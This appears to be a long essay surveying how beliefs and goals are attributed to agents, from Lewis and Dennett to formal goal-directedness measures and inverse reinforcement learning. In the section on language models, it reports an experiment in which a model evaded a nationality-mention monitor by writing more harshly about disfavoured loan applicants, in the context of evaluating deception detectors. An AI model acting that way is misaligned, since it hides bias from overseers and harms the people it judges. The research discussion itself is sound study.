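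Lewis later made the link between experience and action more precise. A probability function and a value function fit Karl if, whatever he might experience, he would then take an action with the highest expected value. The interpreter calculates that value after updating Karl's probabilities on the experience, by ruling out the possibilities it excludes and scaling up the rest. The interpreter has a lot of evidence, including how Karl would act after experiences he will never have, but Lewis argued that it still leaves Karl's beliefs and desires badly underdetermined.

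Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, gives an example with three possible worlds that Karl could not tell apart by any experience or choose between by any act. They might differ only in what happens in a galaxy he will never see. Together they have a probability of 0.6, and the other worlds share the remaining 0.4.

| Reading | World 1: probability, value | World 2: probability, value | World 3: probability, value | Expected value of the group |
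|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1, 3 | 0.2, 6 | 0.3, 9 | 7 |
| Twisted | 0.3, 7 | 0.3, 7 | 0, 5 | 7 |
| Mirrored | 0.3, 9 | 0.2, 6 | 0.1, 3 | 7 |

On the original reading, the expected value of the group is (0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.6 = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7. On the twisted reading it is (0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0 × 5) / 0.6, which is also 7. Since Karl's acts never separate the three worlds, each of his options has the same expected value on both readings.

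New evidence doesn't help us tell which reading is right. Suppose Karl sees something that rules out other worlds with a total probability of 0.2. He divides every remaining probability by 0.8, so the group's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.75 on both readings. The proportions within the group don't change, so its expected value stays at 7. Karl still makes the same choices on both readings, although on the original reading he thinks world 3 is the most likely and best of the three, and on the twisted reading he is certain it isn't the actual one.

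If Karl's brain stores beliefs and values separately, we might be able to tell some readings apart, but not all of them. Elliott considers combining the beliefs from one reading with the values from another. The original beliefs with the twisted values give the group an expected value of 6, and the twisted beliefs with the original values give 4.5, so the two belief states could in principle lead to different behaviour. But this cannot separate the original reading from the mirrored one, which reverses both lists, because combining the beliefs of either with the values of the other gives 5.

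The argument also assumes that Karl's basic values never change. If they change depending on what he believes, two readings that agree today could predict different choices later. Elliott imagines that Karl comes to care more and more about someone's welfare only if he thinks they are in a loving relationship. A reading on which he doubts the relationship would then predict the wrong choices. Elliott thinks people's values seldom change systematically enough to remove the underdetermination, though this is a guess about psychology and not part of the proof.

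### Bubbles and eligibility

Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, develops Lewis's argument with a stranger rival interpretation. Karl sees a pile of banknotes out of reach on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end so that the notes fly up and he can catch them. We would naturally say that he wants to be rich and thinks he lives in an ordinary world. But he would do the same if he thought that things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and he wanted to be rich in a world like that.

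Williams describes a bubble, a region large enough to contain everything Karl perceives and does. Karl's evidence and actions would be the same in an ordinary world and in its twin, where nothing exists outside the bubble. We can therefore move probability and value from the ordinary worlds to their twins without changing any of his choices. If having beliefs were only a matter of fitting evidence and choices, there would be no fact about whether Karl thinks about distant stars or only about a bubble in which there appear to be stars.

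Lewis's own sketch of the argument depends on how Karl decides. The sketch swaps the probability and value of an ordinary world with those of its bubble twin. This swap does not change Karl's choices if he evaluates an act by what he would expect to be true on learning that he had done it. Lewis preferred causal decision theory, in which Karl considers what the act would lead to under each hypothesis about how the world works, and weights each result by that hypothesis's probability.

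In Williams's counterexample, announcing a new tax is worth 10 in an ordinary world and −100 in a bubble surrounded by hellfire. Karl gives the bubble hypothesis a probability of 0.02, so the announcement is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8. Swapping only the two worlds in which he makes the announcement raises the probability of the bubble hypothesis to 0.5 and lowers the announcement's value to −45. Williams repairs the argument by swapping the two hypotheses along with everything that could happen under each. Karl's choices then stay the same under causal decision theory as well.

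Lewis concluded that fit with behaviour could not be the only test of an interpretation. Some contents are better candidates for belief and desire than others, regardless of fit, and he called this eligibility. An interpreter should prefer attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived the subject's life, a requirement close to Grandy's principle of humanity. Lewis thought it would be unintelligible for someone to have a basic craving for a saucer of mud. He also limited what an interpreter can assume people find plausible before they have any evidence, and how contrived the content of an attitude can be. For example, we should not credit someone with a basic desire to live a long life unless he was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks.

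Lewis's justification came from his account of what beliefs and desires are. He held that we all have a tacit theory of how people work, called folk psychology, and that "belief" and "desire" refer to whatever states come close enough to playing the roles it describes. Folk psychology includes assumptions about what people can sensibly want, so on this view eligibility is part of what it takes to have a desire, and an interpreter who ignores it has misunderstood the word "desire". Elliott compares the eligibility constraint to choosing a zero and a unit for a temperature scale, which we need in addition to knowing which things are hotter than others. Both this comparison and Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and centigrade make the problem look milder than it is.

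Eligibility gives us a reason to reject the bubble, but philosophers have mostly developed the idea for words, some of which seem to pick out more natural properties than others. For example, "green" picks out a more natural property than "green if examined before the year 2100, and otherwise blue". Williams is sympathetic to a version of Lewis's strategy, but finds it much harder to apply such a ranking to thoughts unless they have a structure like that of language. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that the rival probability functions in Jeffrey's theory need not differ in naturalness. The optimistic and pessimistic employees both think about promotion and dismissal in ordinary terms.

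### The trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing representation theorem lets an interpreter work out a person's beliefs and desires from physical facts. To do this, a theorem would need axioms that are weak enough for ordinary people to satisfy but strong enough to single out one correct account. The interpreter would also need to be able to check the axioms without already knowing what the person thinks. Every existing theorem, they argue, fails to meet at least one of these three requirements, and they call the corresponding failures inapplicability, underdetermination and inaccessibility.

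Their example is a woman named Karla who considers two propositions. One is that it will snow in London in December 2020 and she will have a successful career, and the other replaces London with Copenhagen. She would welcome either, and is far from sure of either. Presumably there is a fact about which she thinks more likely. But, as with the employee, two probability functions can both fit all her preferences and still differ on which proposition is more likely. This also undermines Davidson's method, because the interpreter may not be able to tell which sentences Karla believes, and so has no fixed set of beliefs to which charity could apply.

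**Inapplicability.** Savage obtains a unique probability function, but only by assuming that Karla has preferences over some very odd acts. Every consequence must have a constant act, which produces that consequence in every possible state of the world. If "ice cream in the sun" is a consequence, its constant act has to produce it even when it is raining. A later theorem by Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu needs only two constant acts, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that is still too many. If Karla thinks a meteorite might soon wipe out humanity, she would need to rank an act that has the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives another 200,000 years. It is hard to see how any act could do that, or how an interpreter could offer it to her.

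Elliott is less critical of Savage's assumption. It is more plausible for a person who cares about only a few things, because each consequence can then cover many situations. Someone who cares only about whether they eat today might well have an act available that guarantees a meal in every state worth considering. But most people care about many things, which makes the assumption less plausible for them.

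Other theorems obtain unique probabilities by adding information that choices don't supply. James Joyce adds facts about which propositions Karla is more confident of, which is part of what the interpreter was trying to find out. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditional statements. For example, Karla might rather learn that if dinner is chicken, there will be white wine, than that if dinner is beef, there will be beer. We can offer her chicken with white wine or beef with beer and see which she takes, but no choice of meals would reveal which conditional she would rather learn is true.

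Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, is a more realistic psychological theory that describes how people depart from expected value. It replaces probabilities with "decision weights" and assumes that people first simplify a decision in their heads. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that we cannot infer exactly what a person believes from either the weights or the simplified decision. Psychologists usually fill this gap by talking to their subjects in a shared language.

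Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think the conflict is inherent in the task, because axioms weak enough for everyone with beliefs to satisfy tend to determine only the products of probability and value. They do not claim to have ruled out every possible decision theory.

### What people would choose if they had fewer options

Savage's and Ramsey's theorems require a complete ranking, but a choice shows only which option ranked first. If the walker buys a doughnut, we learn that the doughnut ranked highest at that moment, but not whether the walker preferred the café to going hungry. The usual remedy, which economists call revealed preference, is to ask what the person would choose if only two options were available.

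Elliott argues that this doesn't work in general, because someone who loses options also learns something. In one example, Karl is cycling along a two-lane path when another cyclist comes towards him in his lane. His first choice is to change lanes, his second is to carry on and let the other rider go around him, and his third is to stop. According to revealed preference, he should carry on if he cannot change lanes. But if Karl discovers that he can't change lanes, he may suspect that the other rider can't either, so he may stop.

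Suppose carrying on is worth 10 if the other rider moves aside and −40 if they collide, changing lanes is worth 8, and stopping is worth 0. If Karl thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the other rider will move, carrying on has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, so he prefers changing lanes to carrying on, and carrying on to stopping. If he then finds he can't change lanes and lowers the chance to 0.5, the expected value of carrying on falls to −15, and he stops. His values haven't changed, but an observer who inferred his original preferences from this choice would wrongly conclude that he had preferred stopping to carrying on.

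If Karl lost the option without noticing, he would still try to change lanes, so imagining this doesn't avoid the problem. For the method to work, he would have to learn only that he will either carry on or stop, and nothing about why. But real experiences, such as seeing a fence or a pothole, bring other information with them. The restriction can also be so strange that it changes much of what he believes. If Karl began with a hundred options and suddenly had only the eighty-third and eighty-fourth, he would have to rethink a good deal about how the world works to make sense of the change.

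Giving Karl more options would not help either. If he could make anything come true, he would always choose the best possible world, and we would learn very little about how he ranked the rest. Elliott accepts that revealed preference is reasonable when the restriction on options is small. For example, if a café has run out of soup, what a customer orders instead is good evidence of their second choice. But the theorems require comparisons between options that nobody will ever face, and Elliott concludes that the required link between hypothetical choices and actual preferences does not exist.

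To correct for what Karl learns, an interpreter would have to know what he already believes about fences, potholes and other cyclists. But those beliefs are part of what the interpreter is trying to infer from his choices.

### How Lewis's defenders can reply

Elliott's later paper defends Lewis on the ground that he never relied on representation theorems. It distinguishes a decision theory from its representation theorem. Karla's preferences conform to Jeffrey's theory if at least one probability function and one value function fit them. The axioms of Jeffrey's theorem are much stronger, because mathematicians chose them to get a proof. Folk psychology does not require ordinary people to satisfy these axioms, so Lewis need not accept the trilemma's demand for a theorem that recovers everything from preferences.

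Lewis also had more evidence than preferences at a single moment, because he considered how a person would act after many different experiences. Karl might be afraid of clowns because he would run from anyone with a red nose and silly shoes, even if the circus never comes to town. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis admitted that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic way". The role that matters is the one an inner state typically plays in people like Karl. Karl might therefore believe that he is a fool, even though nothing in his own behaviour suggests it, because he is in the same state that makes other people act as if they thought they were fools.

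Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that we cannot infer Karl's beliefs from his choices until we know what options he thinks he has, and we cannot know that until we know his beliefs. Elliott replies that we can work out his beliefs and options together. Karl might always be certain that only one course of action is possible, and always take it. His choices alone can never rule this out, because doing the only thing you think you can do is always rational. But he would hardly have reached such a belief by learning normally from an ordinary life, so the evidence of his senses counts against it.

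These replies show that Lewis's account can survive the failure of the theorems, but not that it picks out one reading. Elliott agrees with Lewis that fit alone never will. The principles of humanity then have to rule out the other readings that fit, and Lewis only sketched those principles. He thought any serious remaining ambiguity would be a sign that we had not yet found all the constraints, though he accepted some indeterminacy in unusual cases, such as the confused desires of a compulsive thief.

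### Being representable and having beliefs

Even if a theorem delivered a unique assignment of beliefs and desires, its uniqueness would depend on assuming that the person maximises expected value. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that someone whose preferences satisfy the axioms can also be represented as having degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

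For example, we could record each of Karl's degrees of belief as the square of the usual number, and suppose that he takes the square root before weighing his options. The predictions stay the same, but his confidence in heads and in tails is now 0.25 each, which adds up to 0.5 instead of 1. This may be only an unusual way of writing down the same state of mind, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. In the draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott asks when two such descriptions attribute different psychologies and when they differ only in notation. The employee's case is harder to dismiss as notation, because the optimist and the pessimist disagree about whether promotion is more likely than dismissal.

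Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, conclude that representation theorems cannot establish what degrees of belief and values are, or that we ought to maximise expected value. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise notes that the theorems do not guarantee that the probability function we construct from someone's preferences matches that person's actual degrees of belief.

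A philosopher can close this gap by defining having certain beliefs and desires as having preferences that those beliefs and desires represent. This definition is hard to apply to the employee, whose preferences fit two incompatible descriptions equally well. Some economists avoid the question by claiming only that people choose as if they had certain probabilities and values. That claim is enough to predict the employee's choices, but it gives a helper no reason to adopt the optimist's values over the pessimist's.

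## Dennett's intentional stance and its formal versions

Daniel Dennett held that if we can predict something's behaviour reliably and in detail by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, then it really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further question about whether it has them. Saying that people choose "as if" they had certain beliefs, by contrast, usually leaves that question open. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argued that belief is objective, but that an observer can detect it only by predicting behaviour in this way and seeing how well the predictions work.

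### Three ways of predicting

In the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. This should work for everything in principle, but the calculations are usually too difficult. The design stance is quicker because we assume that a thing works as its designer intended. Almost anyone can use it to predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance fails when the clock malfunctions, and predicting what the clock will do when full of liquid helium requires the physical stance.

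The intentional stance ignores design as well. It has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

Dennett gives rules for deciding what an agent "ought" to believe and want. We credit people with every truth that their experience has made available and that matters to their interests. If someone watched a friend load a gun, we assume they know it is loaded, and it would take an outlandish story to persuade us otherwise. A false belief needs a special history, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man may wrongly believe there is a snake on the next barstool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one. The default desires are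 survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain, and bizarre or harmful desires also need a special explanation. We start by assuming perfect rationality and lower the standard as the case requires.

These rules overlap a good deal with Davidson's principle of charity and Lewis's limits on what people can sensibly want. Like those, they don't settle how the walker ranks a doughnut against lunch at the café.

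Speech makes desires look more exact than they are. Dennett imagines a customer ordering baked beans and the waiter asking, "How many?" We often have to name something more specific than we had in mind, and we then acquire an interest in getting exactly that, so an order can partly create the desire it appears to report.

### What makes an attribution correct

Dennett pointed out that a lectern could be treated as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. But the attribution gives us no new power to predict, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

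A thermostat is a borderline case. We can say that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, but the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if an engineer connected it differently, so nothing in the device itself makes its states about temperature. Dennett then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to shop around for boiler fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the machine could do without reorganisation. For a system as complex as a person, he says, a single interpretation is "practically (but never in principle) dictated".

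Dennett thought that radically different but equally good interpretations of a human being were a theoretical possibility with almost no practical importance. He cited the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison with code-breaking. The more coded text we have, the less likely it is that two unrelated ways of decoding it will both make sense.

The thermostat argument is persuasive about what a system's states represent, but it is less helpful with the walker who books a table at the café in the evening and abandons the booking at noon. On both readings, the walker is thinking about a café and a doughnut. The readings differ on which choice was the mistake, and connecting the walker to the world in more ways might not settle which is right.

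### Instrumentalism and real patterns

Critics took Dennett for an instrumentalist, someone who thinks that talk of beliefs is useful for prediction but does not describe anything real. Robert Nozick raised a version of this worry by imagining Martians who could predict everything we do from the movements of particles, as easily as an engineer predicts a thermostat. They would have no use for the intentional stance, so it seems that we would have beliefs from our point of view but not from theirs.

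Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something, even though they could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker phoning in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market, and someone who does not see this has not understood what happened. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is a matter of fact.

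Dennett had also compared beliefs to centres of gravity, but this did not settle the matter. One critic thought centres of gravity were obviously useful fictions, another thought they were obviously real, and both thought they were disagreeing with him. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gave a more precise account based on data compression. It printed several grids of 900 black and white dots, each made by a program that drew five black bars and then changed some of the dots at random. Transmitting a grid dot by dot takes 900 bits, but if the grid contains a pattern, it is shorter to state the pattern and list the exceptions. With 1 per cent of the dots wrong, an efficient code needs about 73 bits for the exceptions, and with 25 per cent wrong it needs about 730. With half of them wrong, it needs all 900, so no pattern is left.

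Dennett holds that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. Beliefs and desires meet this test because they make behavior much easier to predict. For example, we can predict that someone will duck when we throw a brick at them without tracing light from the brick to the eye and signals from the eye to the muscles. Millhouse (2021) proposed a stricter version, in which a system has a pattern if a short program can faithfully interpret it as having that pattern.

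This is a good answer to the charge that beliefs exist only in the eye of the beholder. But as Dennett says, it does not imply that each person has just one set of beliefs and desires. In his example, two observers, Jones and Brown, look at the same noisy array of dots. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones calls noise and uses a more complicated pattern with fewer errors. Both can get rich betting on the next dot if they allow for their error rates, so neither pattern is an illusion.

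Jones and Brown then interpret a woman named Ella. Suppose that of 100 predictions about her, both get 80 right and 4 wrong, and each is right in 8 cases where the other is wrong. Their scores are equal, and if nothing indicates which of them will be right when they disagree, neither can improve by copying the other. One of their disagreements is over whether Ella will kill herself, and Brown correctly predicts that she will. Jones can attribute the error to noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett concludes that both patterns may be equally real and that no deeper fact need make one of them the true account of what Ella believed and wanted. He rejects Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and centigrade because the two temperature scales never lead to different predictions.

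This kind of tie depends on counting every prediction equally. Anyone trying to help Ella would give far more weight to the prediction about suicide than to the one about steak, and might prefer Brown's account for that reason alone. But that preference would rest on a judgement about what matters, which is not in the record of predictions.

Dennett also describes a case closer to the walker's, in which two people agree exactly about what a machine will do in future but take it for two different computing machines. Both think it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are the errors. Dennett says that the question of which machine it really is has no answer. Likewise, there may be no fact about whether the evening choice or the noon choice was the mistake in the walker's booking. Dennett accepts this indeterminacy more readily than Davidson did.

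Dennett's "noise" is whatever an interpretation fails to predict, which is not quite what a helper means by a mistake. If a walker gives in to temptation every day at noon, a helper would call that a mistake, but it is easy to predict and so isn't noise.

### A goal for every system

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) express part of Dennett's idea mathematically. They contribute to research on "as-if agency", which concerns when a system behaves as a rational agent would, regardless of whether it truly is one. They assume an observer who knows the system's complete policy, including how it would respond to inputs it never receives.

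The observer looks for an imaginary environment in which that policy would be the best one. At each step, the environment takes the system's action and returns a sensor value, which the system receives, and a signal of success or failure, which it does not. McGregor and colleagues call this a teleo-environment, from the Greek word for a goal. The aim is for success to occur at least once. A policy π is optimal for a teleo-environment ε if, for every other policy π′,

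Pr(at least one success | π, ε) ≥ Pr(at least one success | π′, ε).

If π is optimal for ε, the observer may attribute ε to the system. ε represents both the system's beliefs about its surroundings and its goals, without clearly separating them. The real surroundings can be quite different from ε. For example, someone who walks to a café that has closed may still be acting optimally for an imaginary street where it is open.

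Every policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, because all policies are equally good in an environment where the system succeeds whatever it does. If a policy is uniquely optimal, knowing the goal would tell us exactly what the system will do. The policies that are uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment are the deterministic ones, which never choose at random. A policy that sometimes chooses at random is a mixture of deterministic policies, and it can be optimal only if each of those is optimal too, so it is never the only optimal policy.

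McGregor and colleagues show that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for something by using an environment in which a system that departs from the policy loses any further chance of success. For example, suppose the environment produces sensor values at random, so that every situation can come up. At each step, the system succeeds with probability 1/2, provided that it has followed the policy so far. A system that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually. One that departs from it after three steps has only three chances, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8. Any departure therefore lowers the probability of success. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), gives the formal proofs.

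The theorem proves that the lectern problem also applies to the walker. If the walker's policy is deterministic, there is an imaginary world in which the walker's goal is to do exactly what it does, including the doughnuts. An amplifying system that accepted this goal could only copy the walker, because any attempt to improve on the walker's behaviour would count as failure. The theorem also shows that agents have no special way of behaving that lets us recognise them as optimal for a goal.

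### Beliefs that depend on the goal

McGregor and colleagues ask how the beliefs attributed to a system should change as it gets new information. Ordinarily we would update them by applying Bayes' rule to what the system has sensed and done. In their framework, the observer must also assume that the system has not succeeded yet, even if it has. They call this value-laden filtering.

In their example, a system's first step either succeeds and leads to situation X, with probability 0.9, or fails and leads to situation Y, with probability 0.1. The system cannot tell which has happened. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring a first one. Only the first success counts, so A adds nothing, while B raises the total probability of success from 0.9 to 1. The optimal system therefore always chooses B. Under value-laden filtering, we describe the system as certain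 that it is in Y, even though X is nine times as likely.

People do something similar when they go back to check a front door they probably locked. They act as though the door were unlocked because that is the only case in which going back would help. We could say that they believe the door is unlocked, or that they think it is probably locked but care about the small chance that it isn't.

McGregor and colleagues show that the same choice is available in general. An observer can change the attributed environment so that success happens at most once, and the system's beliefs then follow the ordinary form of Bayes' rule. Under that description, the system assigns X a probability of 0.9 and still chooses B. Two accounts of the system's beliefs fit the same policy, as with the trade between probability and value in Jeffrey's theory.

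A system with limited memory can be harder to describe. In one version of the "absent-minded driver" problem, a driver needs the second exit on a motorway but cannot tell the exits apart or remember passing one. Always leaving means taking the first exit and never leaving means missing both, so the best plan is to leave with probability 1/2 at each exit, which works a quarter of the time. McGregor and colleagues show that when memory limits make the best policy random, as they do here, there may be no attribution that updates by value-laden filtering.

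They acknowledge that the framework permits attributions but does not determine which are better or more natural, and they doubt that the "must do exactly this" reading would ever help anyone explain a real agent. They suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, but they have only begun to work on it. They also acknowledge that the framework cannot distinguish between ways of thinking about the same fact. For example, someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, though both descriptions are true of exactly the same jars.

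Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, impose a stricter requirement that also covers the system's internal states. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world.) The observer assigns a belief to each internal state, and when an input moves the system to a new state, the new belief must be the one that Bayes' rule gives. The system's outputs must also be optimal for its beliefs and goal. This requirement excludes many arbitrary readings, but it tests only whether the beliefs are consistent, so they can still be wrong about the system's surroundings.

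### Scoring the possible goals

Other researchers have tried to rank attributions. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask how likely it is that a system is an agent, which pursues a goal, or a device, which simply reacts to its inputs. They start with equal odds and use Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_d is the average probability that devices of various kinds would behave this way. M_g is the corresponding average for agents with various goals:

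M_g = Σ w_u × π_u(behaviour)

Here w_u is the prior weight of goal u, and π_u(behaviour) is the probability that an agent with that goal would produce the behaviour, allowing for some mistakes.

The two explanations of the thermostat score about the same, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. A program that plays the board game Go may contain a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the description "it wants to win" is short. Orseau and colleagues tested the formula on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices choose each move based on what is in front of them and the direction they last moved, while the agents head for one of the balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

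| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Sets off for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 if agents can change goals, 92.14 if they cannot |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The difference of 6.85 for the direct path corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When the triangle changes balloons, the result depends on whether the observer's model allows agents to change goals.

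If two goals give the observed path the same probability, the test leaves the ratio between them at its starting value, w₁/w₂. In the experiment, all four balloons had equal starting weight, so goals that predicted the same moves stayed tied until the triangle reached a point where their routes diverged. If the routes never diverged, the goals would stay tied.

The results also depend on the list containing only four goals. Suppose we add the goal of making exactly the moves the triangle made. Under the formula Orseau and colleagues use for error-prone agents, the penalty for the 25 steps in circles would then be only ln 26, or about 3.3, compared with 18.01 for the device. This goal would be preferred unless its prior weight were very low. Orseau and colleagues discuss priors that give less weight to longer descriptions, but McGregor and colleagues are right that their theorem poses a challenge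 to any test of this kind.

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, applies Bayesian inference to a moral question. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy preferences, so it needs a way to find them in a world that physics describes without mentioning agents. Oesterheld uses cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. In its basic form, Bayes' rule says that a structure x in such a grid has utility function u with probability

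P(u | x) = P(u) × P(x | u) / P(x).

The difficult part is P(x | u), the probability of finding such a structure if it had those preferences, because it requires a view about how preferences show up in physical things. If two utility functions make the structure equally likely, the ratio of their probabilities again stays the same as in the prior. Here the prior has moral consequences because it affects whose preferences count and what those preferences are.

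MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a goal helps us predict behaviour, compared with guessing at random. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision with n possible actions,

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(action | situation) − log(1/n)].

The policy π_β is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). It chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always chooses the best action when β is large. E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

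Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. With the best-fitting β, the average log probability of its moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 under random guessing. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score for the goal of getting cheese. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

Neither rescaling the utilities nor reversing the goal changes the score. The mouse scores 0.19 both for wanting cheese and for wanting to avoid it, because the measure allows a negative β, which describes an agent that reliably does the opposite of what it wants. The score alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to give the mouse more cheese, but MacDermott and colleagues note that a sign could be added to the measure to separate the two cases.

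In another of their experiments, an agent in a small grid with a cliff earned a reward for reaching any of several squares. An optimal agent went to the nearest ones. When the researchers searched for the utility function with the highest score, they found one that valued only those nearest squares and explained the behaviour better than the agent's true reward. If something blocked those squares, a helper relying on this narrower goal would not know that the others were just as good.

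They also prove that if an agent can affect its final target only through certain intermediate steps, it scores at least as high for those steps as for the target. For example, if a walker's route affects whether they have lunch only by getting them to the café, "be at the café" scores at least as high as "have lunch". A helper who relied on the score might therefore take the walker to a café that has no food.

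The score depends on which variables the observer measures. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions, so the researchers recommend measuring a policy's effects on the world instead of its actions. They add that studying a system's internal workings might reveal which variables it aims at.

### Favouring simple goals that are hard to meet by luck

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed a rule that favours goals that are simple and hard to achieve by chance. In simplified notation,

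P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / q(U).

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the utility function U, and q(U) is the probability that a random policy would serve U at least as well as the observed policy does. Suppose one goal takes 20 bits to describe, and one random policy in 2¹⁰ would do at least as well. Another goal takes 30 bits, but only one random policy in 2²⁵ would do at least as well. Their scores, 2^(−K(U))/q(U), are 2^(−10) and 2^(−5), so the rule makes the more complicated goal 32 times as probable.

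If two goals rank every policy in the same order, they have the same q, and each extra bit of description halves a goal's probability. If they share a best policy but rank other policies differently, q can differ, and Kosoy's rule then favours the goal that fewer other policies would serve as well. The rule also distinguishes a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants to avoid it. A mouse that always gets the cheese is as bad as possible at avoiding it, so every random policy does at least as well at avoiding it, and q for that goal is 1. This assumes that systems tend to be better than chance at getting what they want.

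The goal of acting exactly like this person is still a problem. Suppose it takes B bits to describe the person's policy, and the person faces N choices between two options. If random policies choose by tossing a coin each time, only one in 2^N matches the person throughout, so this goal scores 2^(N−B). B stays fixed while N grows, so over a long life this goal can outscore the ordinary goals the person pursues imperfectly. Drawing random policies in a way that favours short programs would prevent this, because the person's own policy would then be drawn with probability about 2^(−B), and the score would stay near 1. But we cannot learn which way of drawing policies is right by observing the person. A preference for simplicity is also not enough on its own, since Armstrong and Mindermann show that the simplest decompositions of a human policy include degenerate ones.

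### Animals and language models

Dennett's procedure begins with what a creature ought to want. We have a good idea of what an animal wants before we observe its behaviour, because evolution has given animals fairly predictable needs for food, safety and mates. We can then use its behaviour to work out the rest. We have no comparable list of needs for a language model, which learns to produce text and then goes through further training. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) compare models with animals and argue that it is hard to attribute beliefs and intentions to models, especially in simple conversations.

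The problem arose because researchers testing tools to detect strategic deception by AI systems need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Misleading behaviour is not enough to make an example deceptive in this sense, since a stick insect misleads predators by its shape and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player who bluffs is trying to change what an opponent believes. A dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play might be doing something similar, or may only have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably just learned a habit.

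Smith and colleagues apply the same test to language models by changing the prompt and seeing how the answers change. They discuss an experiment in which other researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide the information or acquired a reflex of writing harshly about certain people. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely in such a narrow task, but they say further investigation is needed to find out.

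Role-play makes goals even harder to attribute. Language models readily play characters, and many tests of deception place the model in a fictional scenario that encourages lying. A model that lies in such a test may be trying to mislead someone, or it may be following an instruction to play a liar. With a human actor, we could use what we know about the person's life off stage, but Smith and colleagues think a model's beliefs and goals are difficult to work out at best and may be underdetermined.

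## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers when rationality is known

Working out what people want is much easier if we already know their planner, which is how they turn goals into actions, because then only the reward function is unknown. Most research on IRL starts from this assumption. It usually also assumes that the person knows how the environment works, so we can't explain a strange choice by a mistaken belief. Many reward functions still fit the same behaviour, but researchers have worked out exactly which ones for the usual planners.

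### The problem and its trivial solution

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning to machine learning in 2000. They assumed that we know the environment and the agent's whole policy, and that the policy is optimal. The task is to find the reward functions that would make the policy optimal.

The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward expected from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. A policy is optimal if, in every state, no other action has a higher Q-value than the one the policy chooses. Each Q-value is a weighted sum of rewards, so comparing the chosen action with another gives a linear inequality in the rewards. The reward functions that fit the policy are the ones that satisfy every such inequality.

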